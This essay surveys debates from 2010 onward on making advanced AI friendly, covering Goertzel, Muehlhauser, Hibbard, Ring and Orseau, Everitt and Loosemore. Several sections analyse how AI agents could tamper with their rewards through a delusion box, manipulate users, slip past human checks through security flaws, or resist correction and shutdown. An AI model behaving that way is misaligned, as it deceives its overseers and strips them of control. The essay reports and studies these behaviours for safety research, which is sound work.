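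In 2010 Goertzel wrote about his work on his blog, and readers who shared the Singularity Institute's outlook left comments hoping it would fail. One reader told him that going ahead without being 100 percent sure an AI was safe meant "committing the Holocaust." Goertzel (2010) answered on 29 October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The Scary Idea was his name for the claim that anyone who builds an advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably cause the involuntary end of the human race. He agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, as could nanotechnology and biotechnology, but he saw no good reason to think it probably would.

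### Four premises

Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear statement of the argument, so he assembled one from what people around the institute had told him. It has four premises:

1. Very few of all possible minds would be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values may soon lose its respect for them.
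3. Once an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and humans have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AI has a provably friendly design, a hard takeoff will probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense for anyone who accepted the premises. Readers of LessWrong, a group blog started by Yudkowsky, discussed Goertzel's objections in a long 2010 thread with the same title as his essay.

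Goertzel found the claim about possible minds plausible, although he suspected that great intelligence might give a mind a sense of connection with the universe that would discourage it from crushing others. One LessWrong reader went further and argued that a highly intelligent machine would need empathy, because destroying people would end the otherwise endless gains from cooperating with them. Another cited the economic principle of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still benefits from employing him, because his typing frees her to operate. Likewise, an AI that did everything better than people might still gain by trading with them.

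Others replied that a superintelligence could take its trading partners apart and use the matter for something more productive, whereas the surgeon cannot turn her secretary into a second surgeon. This is a strong argument against relying on a machine's self-interest, but it is weaker against Goertzel's own plan to build a machine that cared about people from the start.

Goertzel doubted that human values were fragile, because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. A LessWrong reader thought he had misunderstood the worry. The reader thought the main danger was that programmers would underestimate how hard it is to give a machine even roughly human values, and would settle for a crude substitute. Goertzel called human values "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting," and thought people grasp them mostly through habit and empathy. He took this vagueness as a reason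 not to expect a proof of safety, and his critic took it as a reason for extra care. Both conclusions are reasonable, because it is hard to prove anything about a vague goal and easy to get the goal wrong.

Goertzel considered a hard takeoff possible but could not estimate the odds. He thought it very unlikely until an AI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress toward that point to be fairly gradual, which would give people some warning. He also had no strong sense of how a hard takeoff would end if the AI seemed friendly but had not been proven so. He thought the outcome would depend on features of the AI that researchers had yet to discover by experiment.

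On LessWrong, critics compared such an AI to ordinary software, which nearly always has bugs in the parts nobody has tested. They argued that an AI that improves itself would probably have bugs in the parts meant to keep it from killing people. One reader suggested that the machine could fix its own bugs, as some programming tools already did. But a machine with a mistake in its goals would have no reason to fix it, a problem Yudkowsky had tried to solve in 2001.

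The comparison with software is good evidence that the first version of an AI will contain mistakes, but not that those mistakes will be fatal. Programmers usually find a bug after it has done limited harm and then correct it. They lose that chance only if the AI becomes too powerful to correct before they notice the mistake, so the argument depends heavily on a hard takeoff.

Several readers also looked for a single document that set out the whole argument. The closest anyone found was Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, although one reader said Goertzel's version matched what people on LessWrong had been saying all along.

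### Proof or experiment

Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an advanced AI safe. A proof would apply to an idealized computer, but a real one obeys physical laws that scientists still revise. The proof would also need a precise mathematical definition of safety. He also suspected that any system able to reach high intelligence on affordable hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it would take far too much computing power to run.

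The point about physics is weak, because engineers' bridge calculations depend on physics too. The point about definitions is much stronger. A proof that a machine will always pursue a certain goal is no help if the goal is wrong, as Yudkowsky's own smiley-face example shows.

Goertzel wanted researchers to build artificial toddlers, robot maids and video game characters, study their ethics along with their thinking, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an AI nanny to watch over everyone. He thought that if researchers waited for a proof of safety, people would die of diseases that advanced AI could help cure. He also worried more about malicious people misusing early AIs than about a hard takeoff.

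One LessWrong reader proposed a compromise under the slogan "Open loop until we have a proof." AIs could design improvements to themselves, but would have to hand the code to researchers instead of running it. Meanwhile, they could help find a provably friendly design. The reader thought this safer than building no AI until a proof existed, because a project that refused to use AI would fall behind reckless rivals. Another reader asked what would stop an AI from installing the improvements itself through a security flaw. That danger grows as the AI gets better at finding flaws, so the compromise becomes less safe as the AI becomes more useful.

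A further objection concerned competition between copies of an AI. If its creators published its code, or thieves stole it, several copies could begin improving themselves. Each would have to choose how long to spend checking that its successor shared its values, and the copy that checked least would get ahead. This objection was awkward for Goertzel because his own project was open-source.

### Combining what people want

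A machine without a proof of safety still needs goals. That March, Goertzel (2010) had proposed choosing them through *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, which he presented as a simpler alternative to Yudkowsky's collective volition. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI acts on what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

Goertzel began with one of Yudkowsky's examples. Fred wants to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that Fred hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky concluded that the murder was not part of Fred's volition. Goertzel rewrote the story so that Fred wants to marry Susie because she unconsciously reminds him of his mother, and would be disgusted if he understood this. By the same reasoning, Fred does not really want to marry her. Goertzel thought most people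 would be extremely wary of a machine that told them such things and then acted on them. He used "volition" to mean what a person actually chooses, so by his definition Fred's volition was to kill Steve and marry Susie.

Goertzel's method starts with each person's goals and beliefs together, because many goals depend on beliefs. For example, a man who wants to cut down an old oak because he thinks it is rotten might want to keep it if he learned it was sound. The AI then searches for one set of goals and beliefs that scores well on logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to people's own sets, and evidence for its beliefs. Goertzel wanted to favor accurate beliefs without letting them always override people's preferences, since nobody can be sure how a person would react to losing a false belief.

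Goertzel and Pitt's *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) compares Yudkowsky's method with Goertzel's using the example of Bob Jones, who longs to kill all Martians but aspires to be nonviolent. Yudkowsky's method discards the longing because it conflicts with Bob's aspiration. Goertzel's discards it because few people share it and it does not fit the most compact and consistent account of human values. If most people wanted to kill Martians, Goertzel's method might keep the longing. Goertzel admitted that his method would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than Yudkowsky's. He suggested collecting people's goals only when they were in a reflective mood, which would exclude passing rages but still include settled hatreds.

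He accepted this partly because he thought people should outgrow their faults themselves. If Fred is wrong to marry Susie, finding that out is part of Fred's life, and a machine that decides for him takes that away. Goertzel also had some experimental evidence that extrapolation could go wrong. When he used a reasoning program to repair an inconsistent set of beliefs one at a time, the result was sometimes very far from the original set, even though a consistent set lay close to it. He acknowledged that this procedure was not quite what Yudkowsky had proposed.

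Goertzel left many important details open, including how to calculate the average, which determines how much a lone dissenter counts. Suppose nine people want to spend none of a $10 million fund on space travel and one wants to spend all of it. If the AI minimizes the average distance between its choice and theirs, it spends nothing. If it squares each distance before averaging, it spends $1 million. With higher and higher powers, its choice approaches $5 million. Ed Porter commented on the post that a minority's strong desire should sometimes outweigh a majority's weaker one, which a measure of similarity does not capture by itself.

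Goertzel considered the open details an advantage, because different groups could apply the method in different ways and argue about the results. He also thought researchers could test a simple version immediately on programs with explicitly stated goals. He did not claim that the method would make an AI provably friendly. Two days later, in *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (2010), he aimed only to build AIs whose benefits people could "somewhat reliably" predict.

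### Nine ways to improve the odds

Goertzel and his colleague Joel Pitt did not believe that anyone could guarantee a friendly AI, but they thought its makers could make friendliness significantly more likely than not. They recommended nine measures:

1. Design the AI to acquire and combine several kinds of ethical knowledge.
2. Teach it ethics through rich interaction suited to its stage of development.
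3. Give it a stable hierarchy of goals.
4. Keep the early stages of self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved.
5. Link it tightly to the global brain of people, computers and the Internet.
6. Help people with opposing views to reach a deep consensus.
7. Create a community of AIs that support one another.
8. Develop AI software and the theory of AI ethics together, at a measured pace.
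9. Develop advanced AI sooner rather than later.

Teaching is central to the plan. People would play alongside OpenCog characters in a game world, reward or scold them, and explain why. A character would learn to share before anyone taught it about justice, because abstract rules would mean little to it without that experience. Its teachers would have to obey their own rules, since it would also learn by watching them.

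But Goertzel and Pitt did not want to copy the human mind completely. People pursue conflicting goals, drop them without noticing, and often abuse power when nobody can check them. So they wanted the AI to have explicit top goals from which it would derive the rest. This is closer to Yudkowsky's 2001 design than one would expect from Goertzel's earlier criticisms of it. However, the top goals of their early OpenCog characters included keeping up their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company, and Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that they had not chosen these to promote friendliness.

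They also wrote that human empathy has physical roots, such as an infant's contact with its parents and people's ability to breathe in time with one another. A character in a video game has none of these. They used the point to argue for engineered goals, but it also means that lessons that work on children may fail on OpenCog.

The fourth measure is meant to catch such failures. An AI that consults people and other AIs while it rewrites itself is less likely to go wrong unnoticed. It would need a strong built-in desire to do so, because consulting them would slow it down. The community of AIs depends on this measure too. Its members could correct one that went wrong, but Goertzel and Pitt conceded that the others would be powerless against a member that underwent a hard takeoff.

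They now preferred to call their method for choosing the AI's goals "coherent blended volition", because "aggregated" had made people think of a plain average. People would do the blending themselves, with the help of better Internet tools. The model was a method used in South Africa as apartheid was ending, in which people with deeply opposed views explored possible futures together in detail. A blend succeeds only if everyone agrees that it contains enough of what matters most to them. This protects minorities better than an average does, but it could let a stubborn few block any agreement.

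Goertzel and Pitt wanted advanced AI soon because they feared that better technology would eventually let people who cared little about ethics build it by brute force. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2001. This is a good reason to hurry only if the people hurrying also know how to make their AI safe.

They believed "intuitively" that openness was probably safer than secrecy. They reasoned that outsiders could find flaws in published code, and they distrusted any elite group that claimed to know what was best for everyone. Such a group might also lose control of its work to a defector or a government. They admitted that terrorists could copy an open project, but observed that terrorists had so far made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in print. That observation does not answer the LessWrong argument about competition, which assumes only that rivals are impatient. Even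 if an open project follows the fourth measure, others can take its code and skip that measure.

They also did not expect governments to ban the work. They thought that any country that did so would fall behind the others, and that no law could distinguish work toward general intelligence from work on ordinary useful software. A workshop of a dozen experts had failed to agree on a test for telling the two apart. Hibbard's 2003 draft had avoided the problem by counting a machine's operations per second.

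### Whether a well-raised mind stays kind

In January 2012, Goertzel began a written debate with Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director. They agreed in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) that artificial general intelligence was likely that century and that it could destroy humanity or be the best thing that ever happened to it.

Goertzel described a class at Rutgers University in 2010 where the institute's Anna Salamon told his students that a superhuman AI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. She argued that a mind chosen at random from all possible minds would have practically no chance of being friendly. He replied that nobody proposed building a random mind. He planned to give an AI goals that looked friendly and a roughly human-like design, then raise it with care and bring it into society. By his account, she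 fell back on saying that the risk was not zero. He asked the institute to give up its claim, which he called the Scary Idea, publish a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition.

Muehlhauser conceded that although many people at the institute held the view, nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to write one for whatever he still believed after working through the details.

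In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser argued that the goal programmers give a machine will almost certainly differ from what people want, because people's wishes are complex and nobody fully understands them. He said a very capable machine would pursue its given goal anyway and, as Yudkowsky had warned in 2001, protect it from change. This argument does not depend on the machine having a random mind.

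The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Goertzel answered that the important question was which combinations were likely in practice. He expected a highly intelligent system to drop a stupid goal, such as turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse, if it could learn from the world and revise its aims. He thought the same would happen to a machine built only to calculate the digits of pi, though one reader pointed out that some intelligent humans already devote their lives to pi.

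Each argument can also be used against the man who made it. If experience can change a superintelligence's goals, it can change those its human teachers gave it. Goertzel had himself doubted in 2001 that kindness would last through many generations of machines, so he needs to explain why stupid goals would fade and kind ones would not. And if a machine protects its goals, as Muehlhauser believed, a machine that had truly learned humane values would protect those too. Muehlhauser's case for disaster therefore depends on the teaching going wrong.

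Goertzel and Muehlhauser predict different things. If Goertzel is right, a well-taught AI should apply its lessons in situations its teachers never covered, and keep doing so as it grows more capable. A capable AI that starts with a pointless goal and can revise it should tend to abandon it. If Muehlhauser is right, the AI with the pointless goal should keep it and resist attempts to change it, and the well-taught AI should turn out to have learned something slightly different from what its teachers meant, with worse results as it grows more powerful. Both views are compatible with good behavior from a weak AI under patient teachers, so Goertzel's artificial toddlers could help settle the matter only if researchers watched how their goals changed as they grew, or if they turned out badly despite a careful upbringing.

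Neither man claimed to have proved his case. Goertzel strongly believed that OpenCog would be benevolent "if raised properly," but said he could rationally defend only the claim that it might be. He thought the institute's arguments likewise showed only that a superhuman AI might plausibly kill everyone. He added that in a modern democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This fairly describes how societies treat most new ventures, but most ventures would not threaten everyone outside them if they failed, as a superhuman AI might.

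## Hibbard's redesign of 2011 to 2015: utility computed from a world model

Hibbard gave up his original scheme in September 2012. In a short note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that a machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. His 2004 and 2008 papers contained the same error. He credited Marcus Hutter's 2005 book on universal AI and a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem. Robin Lee Powell had warned him of much the same problem in 2006.

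Hibbard still thought Yudkowsky was wrong to say that the 2001 machine would fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, but he called that argument "moot" now that he had admitted what he saw as the true error. It was moot in that he no longer defended the 2001 design, but the fault Yudkowsky alleged is separate from the one Hibbard admitted, and a design can have both.

Hibbard had begun work on a replacement the year before, after several researchers at a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence showed mathematically how a machine might defeat its designers' intentions.

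### Agents that deceive themselves

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Dewey argued that a reinforcement learner will change its surroundings to secure its rewards, whether or not it does what the rewards were meant to encourage. He proposed an agent that is unsure what to value, so it assigns probabilities to a pool of possible utility functions and revises the probabilities as it learns. A utility function gives each possible history or outcome a number, which an agent tries to make as high as it can.

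A later commentary, *Value learners & wireheading*, illustrates this with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to a customer's home or workplace. If the drone estimates a 70 percent chance that the customer wants lunch at work, it flies there unless it learns otherwise. Dewey's agent judges each possible future by the beliefs about value it would hold in that future, so the drone has a reason to find out what the customer wants. But a smarter drone might also persuade the customer to eat wherever delivery is easiest.

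In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied a simpler way for an agent to cheat. They imagined a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can program to show it anything it likes, and asked which of four kinds of agent would use it.

A reinforcement learner would use the box. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent expects an average reward of r without the box, and it believes with probability P that the box exists. If it tries the box, it can expect at least P, because a working box always gives a reward of 1. If it doesn't, it can expect at most P × r + (1 − P), even if it would always receive 1 in a world without a box. The box is therefore the better choice once P exceeds 1 / (2 − r). An agent that averages 0.5 without the box will use it once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists, and it can become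 more certain by exploring.

An agent that wants to reach a goal quickly would also use the box if it judges success by what it observes. In Ring and Orseau's version, each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If the agent can fake success in three steps but would need ten to achieve it, a 1 percent chance that the box exists is enough to justify trying to use it. An agent that tries to predict its observations would set the box to show a sequence it could always predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent would not use the box constantly, because the box hides the part of the world the agent could still learn about.

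The reinforcement learner is the most worrying of these agents because it needs to fake only its reward and can still observe everything else accurately. Ring and Orseau also considered what would happen if the outside world could rewrite the agent's program. An agent that already gets perfect reward from the box can lose it only if something changes its program, so it would behave like a machine built purely to survive. Their argument covers a simplified case, but it suggests that a powerful machine would not remain passive while people decided whether to switch it off. According to *Delusion Box*, a reference page, Yudkowsky had earlier argued that AIXI, Hutter's ideal reinforcement learner, would find ways to control the channel through which its users rewarded it.

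### Judging the world through a model

Hibbard looked for a solution in his own behavior. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he described caring about his dogs while they were out of sight. He was confident they were in the kitchen, and he believed they were resting because he couldn't hear them. He judged their happiness by his mental picture of them, which he had built from past observations. If he watched a film that evening, he would see and hear things that were not happening, but they would not change his picture of the real world because he knew films were make-believe.

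He wanted a machine to work the same way. It would first learn a model of its environment, meaning a program that predicts what the agent will observe after each of its actions. If h is the history of everything the agent has done and observed, the agent chooses the program q with the highest value of

P(h | q) × 2^(−length of q in bits)

The agent scores each program by multiplying the probability that the program would have produced the history by a factor that halves with each extra bit of program length. Suppose a 10-bit program gives the history a probability of 0.01 and a 14-bit program gives it 0.1. The longer program fits ten times better, but its four extra bits divide its score by 16, so the agent chooses the shorter one.

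The agent then computes utility from the model. The model has internal states, which represent things in the world that the agent may be unable to see. If z is one possible history of those states, the utility of h is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z), added up over every z

The agent scores each possible state of the world and weights that score by the probability the model assigns to that state. Hibbard gave the example of a utility function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. If the model assigns an 80 percent probability to Smith being healthy, the utility is 0.8.

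Finally, the agent chooses an action. It values a history at

v(h) = u(h) + γ × v(ha)

where a is the best action available, v(ha) is the average value of the histories that might follow that action, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later utility count for less.

The important change is that utility depends on the agent's actions as well as its observations. An agent that scores only its observations has no reason to prefer real ones to fake ones. Hibbard's agent has a record of programming the delusion box, and its model attributes whatever appears there to the box, so the agent learns nothing about John Smith from a picture of him looking healthy.

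### A lamp and a covered camera

Hibbard gave two examples of agents that would leave the box alone. In the simpler one, the hidden variable can be pictured as a lamp in another room. At every fourth step, a coin toss decides whether the lamp is on or off, and it stays that way until the next toss. The agent sees the lamp through a camera and guesses at each step whether it will be on or off at the next. The agent can also cover the camera with any picture it likes.

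An agent that watches the lamp is certain of three guesses out of four and has an even chance on the guess before each toss, so its average score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4, or 0.875. The table compares Hibbard's agent, which scores a point when its guess matches the lamp, with a reinforcement learner that scores a point when its guess matches what the camera shows.

| What earns the point | Watching the lamp | Keeping the camera covered |
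|---|---:|---:|
| The guess matches the camera's picture | 0.875 | 1 |
| The guess matches the lamp in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The reinforcement learner covers the camera because it can then always show itself a picture that matches its guess. Hibbard's agent keeps watching the world because it needs undistorted observations to keep its model accurate.

However, the agent's incentive to watch is weaker than it appears from the table. It needs to look only once after each toss, so it loses nothing by covering the camera for the other three steps. Hibbard noted that in a world without chance, an agent that had learned an accurate model would place no further value on observing. More importantly, such an agent also has nothing to gain from deceiving itself. He acknowledged that he had only examples and no proof covering a broad class of agents.

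In 2002 Hibbard had admitted that nobody could prove a machine's values wouldn't drift. He now proved that an agent able to rewrite itself would never choose to change its utility function, because it would judge every proposed change by the function it already had. The proof assumes that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a definite gain. It does not cover accidents, and Hibbard warned that an agent might make a mistake or fail to stop other agents from corrupting it.

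### How to tell a machine what people value

Somebody still has to decide what a model-based agent should value. Hibbard and Muehlhauser argued about this in the spring of 2012 in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*. Hibbard held that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser generally agreed, but pointed out that being able to learn values does not make a machine motivated to act on them. He wrote that billions of possible goals lead to human extinction, and that getting the first superintelligence to pursue human values would be like getting the first atomic bomb to explode in the shape of an elephant.

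Muehlhauser also described a genie that carries out its instructions literally. If someone tells it to maximize pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds in constant bliss. Hibbard replied that pleasure did not accurately summarize human values, and that no one could write down a summary that did. He compared values to language. Linguists had spent generations writing down rules, but programs based on those rules worked poorly, while programs that learned from large samples of real language did better. He expected machines to learn values the same way.

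Muehlhauser asked how anyone would turn "learn human values and maximize that" into a utility function. Hibbard admitted he had no proof of a solution. He thought hatred between groups was the hardest issue, since some people want other groups subjugated or dead. Designers might need what he called "semantic surgery" to remove such wishes from the values they gave the machine without changing the people who held them. But someone would have to decide which wishes to remove, and Hibbard had spent years objecting to leaving such choices to the institute's programmers.

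Hibbard still feared the machines' wealthy owners more than a technical failure. Muehlhauser suggested slowing AI down by persuading leading researchers of the danger, or by having governments treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, but acknowledged that this might start an arms race. Hibbard thought a slowdown was impossible because businesses, investors, politicians and armies all wanted the technology, and he again put his hopes in a public movement.

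### One machine to learn, another to act

Later in 2012, Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* offered a technical answer to Muehlhauser's question. The institute he had criticized for a decade gave the paper a prize for the best safety paper at that year's AGI conference, as he recalled in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019).

A machine has to be powerful to learn human values accurately, but a powerful machine is safe only if it already has those values. Hibbard proposed to solve this problem by building one machine that learns and another that acts.

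The learning machine observes people for a period set by its designers. It then reports the most probable model of everything it has observed, including each person's values, and does nothing else. Finding out how people respond requires talking to them, and Hibbard gave this job to many independent AIs of about human ability. He proved that the learning machine would have no reason to do anything except report accurately. Its score depends on how well a model explains what has already happened, which no action can change. The machine also does not predict the effects of its report, so it cannot use the report to influence anyone.

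Hibbard's proof assumes that the AIs talking to people would be safe, although nobody knew how to guarantee that for an AI of human ability. His method for finding the best model is also far too slow to use. It checks every program up to the length of one that simply lists all the observations. If that list takes 1,000 bits, there are more than 10^300 programs to check. A practical machine would need a faster method, which the proof might not cover.

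In a companion paper from the same conference, *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, Hibbard proposed using such a model to simulate a planned AI. Designers could explore the futures the AI would aim for and look for dangers before building it. He also discussed the risks of running an AI in a simulation.

### Present people as judges of the future

Hibbard's correction of his 2001 error is in the machine that acts. This machine determines what people as they are now would think of a possible future by querying the simulated people in its model.

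Suppose the machine considers altering a woman's brain so that everything delights her. On a scale from 0 to 1, her altered self would rate her life a 1. The machine instead lets its model of the woman as she is today explore a simulation of the world after the operation, and records that model's rating. If the model is horrified and rates that life 0.05, the machine has no reason to operate. It also counts only people who exist when it starts, because otherwise it could create new people who were easy to please.

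To combine these ratings, the machine passes each one through a curve f that rises steeply at low ratings and more gently at high ones. It then averages the results across all n people:

U = [f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ)] / n

Hibbard did not choose a particular curve, but f(u) = u(3 − u)/2 has the right shape. With it, raising one person's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.135 to the sum, while raising another's from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.065, so the machine would help the unhappier person first. Unlike in the average-happiness example, the machine also has no reason to let unhappy people die, because everyone on the original list still counts.

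As under Hibbard's 2008 rule, a majority can gain at a minority's expense. If nine people's ratings could each rise from 0.8 to 0.9 by pushing a tenth person's from 0.1 to 0, the sum would gain 0.585 from the nine and lose 0.145 from the tenth. But the nine are rating the whole future, so the machine would reject the plan if they minded the tenth person's suffering enough to lower their own ratings.

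Hibbard thought the design would at least rule out human extinction. Every sane person gives extinction nearly the lowest possible rating, he reasoned, so the machine would never cause it as a side effect of another plan. This argument depends on the ratings being accurate. The simulated people explore only a short stretch of each future, while the machine searches for the future they rate highest. Such a search tends to find futures that would impress a visitor but be terrible to live in. Hibbard acknowledged that visualizing a life differs from living it, that human values do not meet the mathematical conditions for a utility function, and that he could not prove the machine would avoid all unintended behavior.

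### Finding people in the model

Because the machine builds its own model, its designers cannot know in advance which part will represent John Smith. Hibbard proposed giving the machine a description of Smith, such as his name and address, pictures of him and recordings of his voice, and having it search the model for a match. If nothing matched, the machine would either fail or keep learning to try to find him. Hibbard assumed that matching algorithms would be available and pointed to active research on recognizing people and objects.

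A wrong match could be worse than no match. If the machine matched the description to a lifelike robot copy of Smith, it might maintain the copy and neglect Smith. This is the same misjudgment problem as in the smiley-face dispute, except that the recognizer now examines the contents of a model instead of faces and voices.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepted that his approach requires an accurate model, but replied that an agent with an inaccurate one would have much simpler problems first. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. He was right that gross errors would show up early. But a model can perfectly predict how pistols and hair dryers behave without any part of it neatly corresponding to "John Smith's health," because the machine learned the model to explain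 its observations and did not need human categories to do so.

The design might also tie the machine to the values people held on the day it started. It would then go on serving opinions they had since abandoned, and nobody born later would count. Hibbard considered having the machine periodically relearn people's values and update its list of people, with those already on the list deciding who else was human. But he also saw a danger in letting the utility function change. His proof that agents preserve their utility functions would not apply to these updates, because they would be part of the machine's definition and the machine would not choose them.

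Hibbard did not choose between the two options or work out how the machine would behave between updates. If it knew that its values would change next year but judged everything by this year's values, it would have a reason to stop people from changing their minds in the meantime.

### Later theory of reward tampering

Hibbard collected his designs in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a book-length draft. He added agents that model their own calculations and used them to address possible conflicts between an agent's current utility function and the definition that produces it. In January 2015 he presented *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, a paper on machines that interfere with the source of their rewards, which in his designs is people.

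By then the institute had adopted part of his approach. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Louie Helm set aside reinforcement learners, because these might hijack their own rewards, and assumed instead that an advanced AI would value states of the world. They cited Dewey and Hibbard for the idea. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was less optimistic. He concluded in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013) that wireheading was still an unsolved problem for self-improving machines above a certain level of ability.

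In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues used diagrams of what can influence what to work out more precisely when Hibbard's idea succeeds. An agent can have an incentive to tamper with something only if the diagram has a path from the agent's actions through that thing to its reward.

In one of their examples, an agent earns reward for moving diamonds to a goal area, but it can also stick fake pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. If its reward depends on what the camera shows, it uses the fakes. Under Hibbard's approach, its reward depends on where it believes the diamonds are. The agent can clear the lens later, so a model that predicts its future views has to keep track of the real diamonds. A suitable reward can therefore encourage the agent to move the real ones.

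Everitt and colleagues found that this works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent may seek out beliefs that the function misreads. Relearning the model can also cause misreadings. Suppose the model stores 90 percent confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still reads the pair in the old order would encourage the opposite behavior. Hibbard would repeat the matching whenever the model changes, so the matching would have to succeed every time.

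A second example bears on the question he left open about updating values. The agent's reward mistakenly favors rocks over diamonds, but a person will correct the mistake if the agent passes by. The agent can also change its own reward by stepping on certain squares. A standard reinforcement learner uses them to make rocks and diamonds equally valuable and collects both.

An agent that judges the future by its current reward function has no incentive to inflate the reward, but whether it resists correction depends on how it plans. If it takes into account that a correction would change its later behavior, it avoids the person who would correct it and collects rocks. If it plans as though it will always follow its current reward function, it has no reason to avoid the person, so the person corrects it and it collects diamonds. Hibbard's machine would need to plan in this second way to accept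 updates to its values, but such an agent will not protect its reward function from accidental damage either.

Everitt and colleagues also considered agents that treat the intended reward as an unknown fact and people's feedback as evidence about it, much as Yudkowsky had proposed for supergoals in 2001. Such an agent gains nothing by falsifying the evidence, because that would not change the fact. But it might question people forcefully to learn faster. Its designers also have to specify how feedback relates to what people want, and if they get this wrong, the agent may ignore a valid correction. Another version works out what reward people would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless routine, so a sandwich drone built this way could not gain by talking the customer into eating at home.

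The team showed that, under certain assumptions, an agent that combines these methods has no incentive to tamper with its reward. They did not claim to have solved the problem of choosing a good reward.

In October 2019, Hibbard wrote that his 2012 paper had been largely forgotten, but that he felt vindicated by *Human Compatible*, a new book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose ideas he found very similar to his own. Both men wanted machines to learn human values instead of following goals written by people. But Russell also wanted the machine to remain uncertain about those values, so that it would have a reason to let people correct it or switch it off. Hibbard's machine lacks that reason because it picks the single most probable model and acts as if that model were right about everyone.

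## Does understanding happiness make a machine value it? The argument since 2013

In 2012 Hibbard told Muehlhauser that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity could learn what humans value. Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College in New York State, went further and argued that a machine that couldn't tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip for everyone would be too confused about the world to become powerful. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied in a 2013 essay that a machine could understand human values without caring about them, an argument that became the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care."

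### The genie and the seed

Bensinger imagined a man who asks a superintelligence to fulfill his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The man reasons that a superintelligence can't be too stupid to understand him or too weak to help him, and that nobody built it to hate him, so the disaster is impossible. He has overlooked the possibility that the machine understands him perfectly but has no motive to do what he meant.

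Bensinger's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine acts on the goals in its program.
2. Programmers have to write those goals into an early version, the seed, before they or the seed fully understand human values.
3. As the machine becomes more intelligent, it learns what the programmers meant. This changes its goals only if the original goals told it to follow what they meant.
4. A superintelligence can therefore know what its makers meant and still pursue something else.

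Bensinger objected to the obvious remedy of telling the seed to adopt the right values once it is clever enough to understand them. He argued that programmers would have to put "the right values" into code for a seed that could not yet interpret the phrase. If they described the target slightly wrongly, the machine would follow that description and turn itself into the wrong thing. They could not ask the finished superintelligence for help, because it would not exist yet.

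MIRI's researchers illustrated the third step with a human example, which Matthew Barnett later quoted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction, but they feel no duty to serve that purpose and still use contraceptives.

The argument establishes that a machine can understand happiness without valuing it, but not how often this will happen. Bensinger had separate reasons for expecting this to happen. Intelligence helps with almost any goal, while friendliness helps with very few. It is also easy to test whether a program has become better at writing programs, and hard to test whether its answers to moral questions have improved.

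### A machine that knows it can be wrong

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, replied that such a machine contradicts itself. The nanny of the title is a superintelligence that tries to make people happy by drugging them against their will. He put Yudkowsky's smiley faces in the same class and thought Hibbard's 2006 reply to them "quite reasonable." His argument also has four steps:

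1. A superintelligence would know that its reasoning can fail. Its abstract concepts are blurred, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut long searches short.
2. When its makers protest that a plan violates their intentions, they give it strong evidence that its reasoning has failed.
3. A machine that goes ahead anyway treats its conclusions as beyond error. Loosemore called this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
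4. No coherent mind could know that it is fallible and act as if it were not, so the machine in these stories is too incoherent to be a superintelligence.

Loosemore added that if anyone did build such a machine, it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, his version for LessWrong, claimed only that the redesign would "(probably)" make it safer.

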